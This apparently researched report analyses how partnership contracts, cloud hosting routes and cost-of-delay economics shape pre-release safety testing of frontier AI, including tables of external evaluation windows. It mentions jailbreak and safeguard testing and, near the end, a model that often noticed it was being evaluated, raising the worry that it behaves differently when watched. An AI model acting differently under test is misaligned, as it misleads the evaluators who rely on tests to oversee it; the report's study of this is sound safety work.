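# How commercial partnerships and product integration affect pre-release safety evaluation of frontier AI

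## How frontier models are tested, released and built into products

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both from the second half of 2026. The company that trains such a model is its developer. Many people use the model only through another company's product, such as a search engine, an office program, a phone or a toy. That company is a product maker. Often a cloud platform, such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Web Services (AWS), hosts the model and sells product makers access to it. Product makers, cloud platforms and investors that have contracts with a developer are its partners.

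Before a developer offers a new model to customers, it tests what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. This pre-release evaluation takes time and staff, and it sometimes reveals reasons to delay the release. Commercial partners have a financial stake in the launch and put their own names on products built with the model, so their contracts could lead to either more testing or less.

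### From the end of training to launch day

Training has two stages. During pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of data. The developer then uses post-training to turn it into an assistant that behaves as intended. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

Testing begins during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which were released on September 1, 2026, describes tests on several checkpoints. The final judgment of risk is based on the release candidate and the trend across the checkpoints before it. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on a pathogen test even if it has the knowledge. The experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for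 help with biological weapons generally used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, while the automated tests for novel weapons ran on the final one. Some of the evidence about the released model therefore comes from tests on a closely related version.

Developers run some checks before their staff can use a model freely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, then restricted use for a period before making the model more widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

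The next step is adding safeguards, though in practice this work overlaps with testing. Safeguards include refusals trained into the model, filters that scan requests and answers, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is on general sale and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted people and organizations. When the filters on the later Fable 5.2 block a biology question, an older Claude model answers instead, as Microsoft (2026) told its cloud customers.

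The time needed to develop safeguards can determine when a model is released. In April 2026 Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and critical software providers, and made general release conditional on new safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. Fable 5 became generally available on June 9, less than three months later according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

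External evaluators test the model too, usually on a smaller scale. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. It also gave outside bodies versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and used their input in its launch decision. One such body is METR, a nonprofit that studies how well models act on their own. METR accepts no payment for this work, but developers give it access and free use of their models. Governments also test models, in the UK through the AI Security Institute (AISI). Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organizations. Outside evaluators' access varies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get "black-box" access, meaning they can question the model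 and read its answers but cannot look inside it, and that they get days rather than weeks.

The developer then decides whether to release the model, guided by its safety framework, a published policy on which test results require which protections before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies defined capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. A developer can usually still release a model that crosses a threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections. Microsoft and Amazon are also among the twelve, but a cloud platform's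 framework does not necessarily cover the models it hosts for others. Amazon's thresholds, for example, refer to Amazon's own models.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents as they appear, thinks decisions about the thresholds come down to the developer's judgment. "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe," wrote Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He thought most of the decisions were good, and he agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, but he complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have crossed it. A decision that rests on judgment leaves more room for outside pressure, including from partners, than one that rests on a fixed number.

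On launch day the developer publishes a system card, a document that reports the tests and their results. Anthropic also issues risk reports, which cover all its models together, on a separate schedule. Developers can amend a system card after launch. OpenAI published the system card for Astra on September 3, 2026 and amended it on three later days that month. OpenAI corrected a set of health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, and added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents built on Astra.

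Partners release the model at about the same time as its developer. Fable 5 became available in June through Anthropic's programming interface and the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 AI Models*. Microsoft began selling Fable 5.2 on November 9, the same day Anthropic announced it in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A same-day sale takes preparation, so partners presumably do their technical and commercial work while the developer is testing the model. Some customers also get the model early. Anthropic let a group of them run their own tests on Fable 5 before launch and published their comments with the announcement.

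### What evaluations measure

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm or cause it on its own. On two long virology tasks, for example, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable.

Evaluations of a model's own conduct test for bad behavior that no user requested, such as deception or going beyond what the user authorized. OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

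Safeguard evaluations measure how hard it is to get past a model's protections. OpenAI tested Astra with automated attackers that could adjust their strategy over several turns, and counted a defense as successful only if the model gave no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. This is a demanding standard. A model with a 1% chance of giving unsafe help on each independent attempt would get through a hundred attempts without doing so only about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

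These aims call for different versions of the model. Evaluators measuring dangerous capability want the safeguards off, while those measuring safeguards would ideally test the launch configuration, meaning the combination of checkpoint, safeguards, instructions and tools that customers receive. Developers often test only part of that configuration. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse, on Astra without its production filters, and noted that the tests measured only one layer of protection. Anthropic tested the conduct of Mythos 5.2 and, according to Microsoft, expects Fable 5.2 to behave similarly. That expectation is reasonable because the two products have the same weights, but it becomes less so the more a product differs from what the developer tested.

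### Four routes into a product

How far it moves depends on the route. For example, a company that sells tax software and wants to add an assistant has to decide where the model's weights are hosted, who writes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message), and who runs the filters.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who writes the instructions | Who runs the filters |
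|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Developer's programming interface | Developer | Product maker | Developer; the product maker can add more |
| Hosting by a cloud platform | Cloud platform | Product maker | Cloud platform, partly to the developer's rules |
| Custom model | Whoever hosts it under the contract | Product maker | Usually the host |

The developer's own app, such as Claude.ai or ChatGPT, is the simplest case, since one company controls everything. The instructions in the system prompt can affect safety on their own. In tests without them, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic reported that the safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of such requests. Our tax company doesn't use that system prompt, so it doesn't get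 this benefit.

If the tax company connects to the developer's programming interface, it writes its own instructions while the model stays on the developer's side. The developer can still filter and monitor what passes through. The company that bills for a model is not always the one that runs it. AWS sells Fable 5 in two ways, and in one of them Anthropic operates the service and AWS only handles the billing (AWS, 2026). Microsoft likewise lists Fable 5.2 in its catalog as hosted by Anthropic.

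In true cloud hosting, the developer hands the model over. On Bedrock, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot enter. AWS offers its own filters, called Guardrails, and may automatically scan traffic for breaches of its rules or the developer's, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. On Azure, developers such as Meta and Mistral set the license terms and the price, while Microsoft manages the hosting. Microsoft does not pass customers' prompts to the developer, and its own content-safety service screens them if filtering is on. Certain customers can apply to have the filters or abuse monitoring modified. Two products built on the same hosted model may therefore have quite different protections.

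A developer can still attach conditions after handing over its model. Some developers require human review of customers' traffic as a condition of letting Amazon offer their models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, from the documentation for its European cloud, AWS does the reviewing and does not share the content with the developer. The developer therefore depends on AWS to notice misuse. Documentation from June 2026 described another arrangement, in which AWS retained data and shared it with developers that required this. The European pages now mark that arrangement as legacy.

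Conditions on a model's use can also be relaxed for some customers. Anthropic classes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", with rules on data retention, safety review and access that apply wherever it is offered (AWS, 2026). Many business customers dislike having their data kept, and AWS and Anthropic are building a system that would let eligible customers hold it in a cloud environment they control. Microsoft says that until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention, even though retention is meant for safety monitoring.

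Custom models differ most from the original. The tax company might upload thousands of completed returns and use Microsoft's platform to fine-tune the model on them. This produces new weights, which the developer's system card does not describe. The host may run its own safety check. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* lists safety evaluation of fine-tuned models among the service's features. Larger partners can negotiate more ambitious arrangements, as Apple did with Google for models based on Gemini, which a later section examines.

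### The question and two opposed expectations

A developer's obligations to commercial partners could change how it tests a model in four ways. A contract could limit the time for testing by fixing a launch date before anyone knows what the tests will find. Charnock and colleagues observe that longer outside evaluations could interfere with release schedules. A contract could also affect which tests the developer runs and how much access it gives to outsiders. It could change who decides, if a partner gains a right to the model or a right to refuse it; the terms between Microsoft and OpenAI are the obvious place to look for such rights. Finally, the partner could ship a different configuration from the one the developer tested.

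A rushed launch with a large partner is poor evidence that the partner caused the rush, because developers would race one another even without cloud contracts. Partnership and thorough testing could also go together without one causing the other, since the most capable models are likely to attract the most partners and tend to get the most testing. Anthropic, for example, may skip expensive studies with human participants for models that don't push the frontier. According to Axios, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of Fable 5's class, and less than three months later it was selling Fable 5 through four channels. This could reflect commercial haste, but the prospect of those sales may also have led Anthropic to fund the safeguards that made release possible.

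One might expect partners to press for speed. A cloud platform that has reserved computing capacity for a model, or a company that has announced a feature built on it, loses money with every week of delay. Another week of testing might prevent a disaster, but such a disaster is unlikely, and most of its victims would not be parties to the contract. A developer that depends on its partners' payments will therefore be inclined to end testing on schedule, even if there is more to check.

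Partners may instead demand reliability and add reviewers. A bank or software company that offers a model to its own customers faces complaints and lawsuits when the model fails, and it can often buy from a rival developer. It has good reason to run its own tests, with staff who do not answer to the developer. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper outside access to increase trust among customers as well as governments. If so, a developer that tests thoroughly should find it easier to win contracts.

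## What partnership contracts promise and what a delay costs

Partners may want a model early or tested for longer, but they can influence the release date only if they have leverage over the developer. A contract could give them leverage, but few of these contracts are public in full. Company announcements reveal some terms, and Anthropic had to disclose many more before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

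### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft began the partnership in June 2019 by investing $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider four years later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The companies ended that general exclusivity in January 2025, but Azure remained the only cloud platform that could offer OpenAI's API, so little changed for product makers that bought their models through a cloud.

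In October 2025 OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. OpenAI and Microsoft also revised their contract, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology no longer covered OpenAI's planned consumer devices. That year OpenAI also committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services. Neither the license change nor the Azure commitment concerned testing, but OpenAI would have to pay for the Azure services mostly by selling access to its models.

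The current terms date from April 27, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a short list of them. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud platform, but they will "ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. This clause sets the order of release but not the date, so OpenAI can postpone a model on every platform without breaking the contract.

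The clause could slow a release, however, because OpenAI apparently can't sell a new product through Amazon while Azure is still preparing to offer it. The clause also joins "cannot" and "chooses not to" with "and". Read literally, this means that if Microsoft could support a product but wanted another month to check it, Microsoft would keep its right to offer the product first and the other clouds would have to wait. The contract probably wasn't meant to let Microsoft delay releases this way, and the full text may well set a deadline that prevents it.

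Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. It lets Microsoft build OpenAI's technology into its own products, with its own safeguards and possibly on its own timetable. OpenAI's list leaves out the important details for safety testing, which are when Microsoft receives a new model and whether it may ship the model before OpenAI has finished its tests.

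The payments changed too. Microsoft used to receive 20% of OpenAI's sales, according to a CNBC report that SiliconANGLE cites, and it paid OpenAI a share of its own AI revenue in return. Microsoft has stopped paying, but OpenAI will keep paying the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap. If a delay costs OpenAI $100 million in sales, Microsoft therefore loses $20 million, unless OpenAI still reaches the cap before the payments end, in which case Microsoft receives the same total later. OpenAI no longer loses a revenue share when Microsoft releases a product late. Both companies probably have somewhat less to lose from a late launch than they did under the old terms.

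OpenAI's payments also continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Earlier versions of the deal tied some of the companies' rights to whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, loosely meaning AI that matches people at most work. A judgment about a model's capabilities could therefore have had large financial consequences. The payments, at least, no longer give either company a reason to prefer one judgment over another.

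OpenAI's list contains no launch dates, no right for either company to postpone a launch for safety, and no mention of the joint Deployment Safety Board through which the two companies have reviewed models. OpenAI may not need a clause to delay a launch, since a company that hasn't promised a delivery date can deliver later, but Microsoft would need one to delay a release by OpenAI.

On the day of the announcement, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that OpenAI's models would reach Bedrock customers within weeks. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic and now sells both companies' models. A late launch by one of them hurts Amazon less than it would hurt a platform with a single supplier, because customers can use the other's model in the meantime. The late developer is worse off, because its customers can switch to a rival without leaving Amazon.

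### Anthropic and its three clouds

A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the US public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it several times before trading began on November 19. The statement is the most detailed public account of any frontier developer's partnerships.

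Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It generally contracts with the customer itself and pays the cloud platform a fee (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*). Anthropic could launch a model without the clouds, but until they offered it too, the company would be launching without the channel that brings in nearly half its revenue.

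Anthropic in turn rents computing capacity from the same three companies and has promised to pay each a minimum amount. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the amounts as of November 2.

| Partner | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Period | Further funding the partner has agreed to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Up to $20 billion, partly dependent on revenue targets |
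| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Up to $15 billion, dependent on computing-capacity milestones |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | – |

Anthropic owes the minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), it can leave the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, although it can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers. Zinner describes some adjustments and exceptions, but none for a developer that earns less because it held a model back. Other suppliers allow more flexibility. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, but from early 2027 either company can end those agreements on 90 days' notice.

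The clearest way a delayed launch could cost Anthropic a partner's money is through Google's further funding. Access to that funding depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months, which a missed launch lowers, and Google can defer the funding tied to revenue targets. In practice the pressure looks weak, because a few weeks' delay barely changes a twelve-month total. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the targets, and by the end of June it had drawn none of the money. Amazon's funding comes in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, which it can do without launching anything.

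Partners can't vote a launch through either. The business partners that invested in Anthropic mostly hold non-voting shares. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the general voting power, while a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the directors. As large suppliers, Amazon and Google could still apply informal pressure.

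Much of the detail in these contracts remains secret. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement, including financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google and the chip company Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets behind Google's funding and the capacity units behind Amazon's. SEC rules allow companies to redact private information that they consider immaterial to investors. Rijo's inventory includes no contract for selling Claude through Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry. Those contracts are the most likely to state how much notice a platform gets before a launch, who may withdraw a model, and which safety conditions the platform must enforce.

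Partners' own filings supply little of the missing information. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus, the part of its filing written for investors, with everything its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the SEC in 2026. Both sides named the relationship in only four of eighteen cases. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but does not name it in the prospectus.

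The disclosed terms therefore give no sign that Anthropic must deliver a model to any partner by a certain date, and none of them allows Anthropic or a partner to delay a model for safety reasons. The unpublished sales contracts could contain both kinds of clause.

### What Anthropic tells investors about delay

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. The company also disclosed that it had delayed the start of pretraining for a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protections against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The delay's effect on customers is unclear. Anthropic did not name the model, give the dates, or say whether the launch schedule had moved, as Radar Digital's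 *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) noted.

Shareholders who bought after reading these warnings will find it harder to complain that a safety delay surprised them. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh both its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This duty is the closest thing to a safety-delay clause in the public documents, but it comes from Anthropic's corporate charter, not from a contract with a partner. It lets the directors delay a release but doesn't specify when they must.

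Commentators dispute how willing Anthropic is to use that room. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down its willingness to accept real costs for safety so that it would sound as much like a normal business as possible. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow frontier development by itself if the rest of the industry carried on. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing gave little space to the risks for everyone else. That focus is to be expected in a prospectus, which exists to inform investors, but the division of risks between investors and everyone else also determines how long testing is in a developer's financial interest.

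### When waiting pays: an illustration

For a developer that cares only about its own finances, waiting d more days to test a model pays if:

(chance of a serious flaw) × (added chance of finding it) × (loss the developer itself would bear) > d × (daily margin lost)

The following illustration uses Anthropic's real revenue and costs. The other numbers are invented.

Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that earlier tests missed. If the flaw exists, two more weeks of testing would have a 20% chance of finding it, and the developer could then fix it. The delay therefore has a 1% chance (0.05 × 0.20) of preventing the harm. If the flaw would do $50 billion of damage across society, the delay prevents $500 million of damage on average.

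*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. That is about $185 million a day. Most of it would keep coming in if a new model were delayed, because customers would keep using the existing models. If the new model would have added 10% to revenue, Anthropic would lose $18.5 million in revenue for each day of delay.

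How much of this is lost margin depends on the compute contracts. Sean calculates that computing cost Anthropic about 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter. If computing costs fell in step with sales, the company would lose the other 42 cents, or about $7.8 million a day and $109 million over two weeks. But Anthropic has to pay for much of its capacity even if it goes unused. If the whole computing bill were fixed, a two-week delay would cost the full $18.5 million a day, or $259 million in total, leaving aside fees to cloud platforms.

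| Share of the damage that falls on the developer | Average loss the developer avoids by waiting | Does waiting pay if computing costs fall with sales ($109 million)? | Does waiting pay if they are fixed ($259 million)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 million | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | $150 million | Yes | No |
| 10% | $50 million | No | No |

The flaw is equally dangerous in every row. The developer waits when it bears all the damage but releases when 90% falls on other people, even though waiting would still prevent $500 million of damage on average. A full assessment of the effects on society would include what customers lose by waiting two weeks for a better model, but in this example that loss would have to be large to make releasing the better choice.

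The middle row shows how a partnership can affect the cost of a delay even if the partner never asks for speed. Anthropic has $69.8 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September 30, or about $191 million a day, slightly more than its daily revenue. It owes this money whether or not a model launches, so the commitments are not themselves a cost of delay, but they keep its costs from falling when sales fall. The effect is smaller if Anthropic can put idle chips to use. It manages its computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool", and might use spare chips for research or for training the next model. The cost of a two-week delay in this example would then lie between the two columns.

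The same numbers also give the best length of delay. Suppose each extra day of testing has a 1.6% chance of finding the flaw if it is still hidden, or about 20% over two weeks. The first day then prevents about $40 million of damage on average, and each later day slightly less. With a fixed computing bill, a developer that bore all the damage should test for about 48 days, until another day's testing is worth less than the $18.5 million it costs. A developer that bore 30% would gain only $12 million from the first day, so it should release at once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of AI competition, has a similar formula, in which the value of delay depends on how fast waiting reduces the hazard and how much profit it gives up.

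Whether a 10% share is realistic depends on the failure. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the developer might bear most of the loss through refunds, lawsuits and canceled contracts. It can't bear most of the loss from a catastrophe, because a company can lose no more than it has. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, to cover. Developers therefore have the least incentive to keep testing for the flaws that could do the most damage.

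A need for cash, however, is a poor explanation for any rush at Anthropic. The company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. Even the higher cost in the example, $259 million, is about 0.2% of that.

The inequality leaves out what a delay costs partners. Apple uses Google's Gemini for Siri, for example, so a late Gemini model could hold up an Apple product at little cost to Google. The inequality also treats the developer's daily loss as fixed, though it depends heavily on rivals. If customers wait and buy two weeks later, the developer loses less than the example assumes. If they sign with a competitor and stay there, the losses continue long after the delay ends.

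### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Because safety slows a team down, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

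A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, while at 1 it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

A case with two teams shows how racing reduces safety. Suppose each team knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the other team stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, since the leader wins and succeeds with probability s. Overtaking is attractive when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s being greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without making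 it attractive for the other team to overtake.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that the danger rises when teams know their own and each other's capabilities, because those teams take more risk. System cards have obvious safety benefits, but publishing a model's pre-release evaluation scores also shows the developer's rivals how close they are.

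Some of the model fits the present industry well. A few developers with similar capabilities watch one another closely and seem to react. After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Anthropic considered releasing a new model to counter its rival's momentum, according to three sources in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic had also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

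Other assumptions fit badly. The model assumes a single race with a single winner, but developers release new AI systems every few months and share the market. Anthropic can trail OpenAI for a quarter and still take in $17 billion. The model also assumes that every flaw is a disaster for everyone, when developers can correct many flaws after launch. Finally, it leaves out partners. A company that owns part of two rivals, as Amazon does, has less reason to care which one wins, so with a say it might reduce the enmity between them, though Amazon's shares in Anthropic mostly carry no vote.

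In the model, the losers suffer from the winner's disaster as much as the winner does. *To regulate or not* (2019) later changed this assumption. In its model, safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly over many rounds, and the risk falls only on developers that ignore safety. The cost-of-delay calculation suggests that a developer that would bear the whole loss itself, like the one in the top row of the table above, would often be careful.

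*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) casts some doubt on that. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but added to a risk that the participant bore personally, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that attitudes to risk could not fully explain the unsafe choices, and that early habits, the opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind also mattered. The participants were individuals in a stylized game, with no boards or lawyers, so the result is weak evidence of how often a developer would cut testing short. It does suggest that making developers pay for all the harm they cause might not be enough.

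Racing may also work against the racer's own interests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, that its rewards may be smaller than they seem, and that cooperation is a real alternative. The paper therefore rejects the prisoner's dilemma model that people who favor racing often use, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The argument is about the pace of AI development in general, but it also applies to launches. If Anthropic brings a release forward to answer OpenAI, OpenAI may bring its next one forward too, and both could end up with less time for testing and the same market share as before.

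### Whether customers punish bad models

Customers may pay for safety, which the race model treats purely as a cost. Amodei argued in September 2026 that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety, and Anthropic's customer base gives this some support. According to Rijo, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 30, and about 250 brought in more than $10 million. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning roughly that customers from a year earlier were now spending nine times as much. When a customer leaves after a bad failure, the developer loses that growth as well as the customer's current spending. In the illustration, this raises the developer's share of the damage, and an increase from 10% to 30% is enough to make waiting worthwhile if computing costs fall with sales.

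Customers react quickly to models they dislike. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models, the strength of Astra, and Fable's data retention, which exists for safety monitoring. If he is right, customers' reactions to both disappointing models and a safeguard slowed Anthropic's growth that quarter.

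The US government has gone further. After Anthropic refused to permit every lawful use of Claude, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The dispute was about how the government could use the models, not about testing, but it shows that a large buyer may punish a developer for being too restrictive. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections as a result.

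Businesses mostly notice failures that affect their own work. A bank will quickly find out if a model gets account balances wrong. It is unlikely to discover that the same model would help a stranger design a pathogen, and it would lose little directly if the model did. Business customers therefore give developers a strong reason to test for reliability and a much weaker one to test for the dangerous capabilities that safety frameworks cover, unless the customers, or the platforms that serve them, test for those capabilities themselves.

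## How much time testers get before release

External evaluators look for dangers that business customers rarely notice, but the developer decides how long they can look. An evaluation window is the time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the date its findings are due. The usual guideline is 20 business days. An EU code of practice describes at least that long as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems.

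### Documented windows

Developers and evaluators have published the length of the testing window for only some models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects figures up to April 2026, with quotes from system cards and METR's reports. miclchen did the research with Claude and checked only some of the results, so the entries credited to miclchen are less certain than the others. The shares are based on weekdays, including the first and last day, with no adjustment for public holidays.

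| Model and release | Evaluator | Window | Share of 20 business days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruited from August 2022; length of access not stated | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | Outside experts | Early March to launch, about 10 weeks | Up to about 250% | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | METR | September 3 to 9 | 25% | miclchen |
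| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | 25% | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 25% | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | About 55% or 75% | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | July 10 to August 1 | 85% | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | 25% at most | Charnock and colleagues |
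| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 19, 2025 | METR | November 4 to 14 | 45% | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | AISI | 8 days from November 13 | 30% | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 15% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 23, 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | April 2 to 9 | 30% | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Length not stated | – | METR |
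| Claude Opus 5.5, September 22, 2026 | METR | Ended by launch day, when METR's report came out | – | METR |

Most testing windows of known length were half the yardstick or less. Among recent models, GPT-5 came closest to it. METR got its first checkpoint 20 weekdays before launch, though it sent OpenAI its preliminary results after 17 weekdays.

The rows cover evaluators with different jobs, so they don't form a single trend. Expert red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o over months. METR mostly measures how well a model completes long software tasks. Its testing window for OpenAI's models grew from five weekdays for o1-preview to 17 for GPT-5, then fell to nine for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI's window for Anthropic's models went from at most five weekdays to six, then three.

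Some of the figures also measure how long testers had access to a model, while others measure how long they spent testing it. AISI spent three working days testing Opus 4.6 but may have had the model for longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had a one-week window for the same model.

### What fits into a week

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. They can run existing tests and try standard attacks, but they usually don't have time to design a new test, adapt an old one to an unfamiliar model, or repeat a test that went wrong.

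The testing of Opus 4.6 shows why testers need time to develop new tests. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behavior, one checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it has recognized a test may behave differently with customers. Apollo gave no formal assessment because learning much more would have required new experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time. In a published summary that Apollo co-wrote, Anthropic said the testing was not evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic released the model on February 5.

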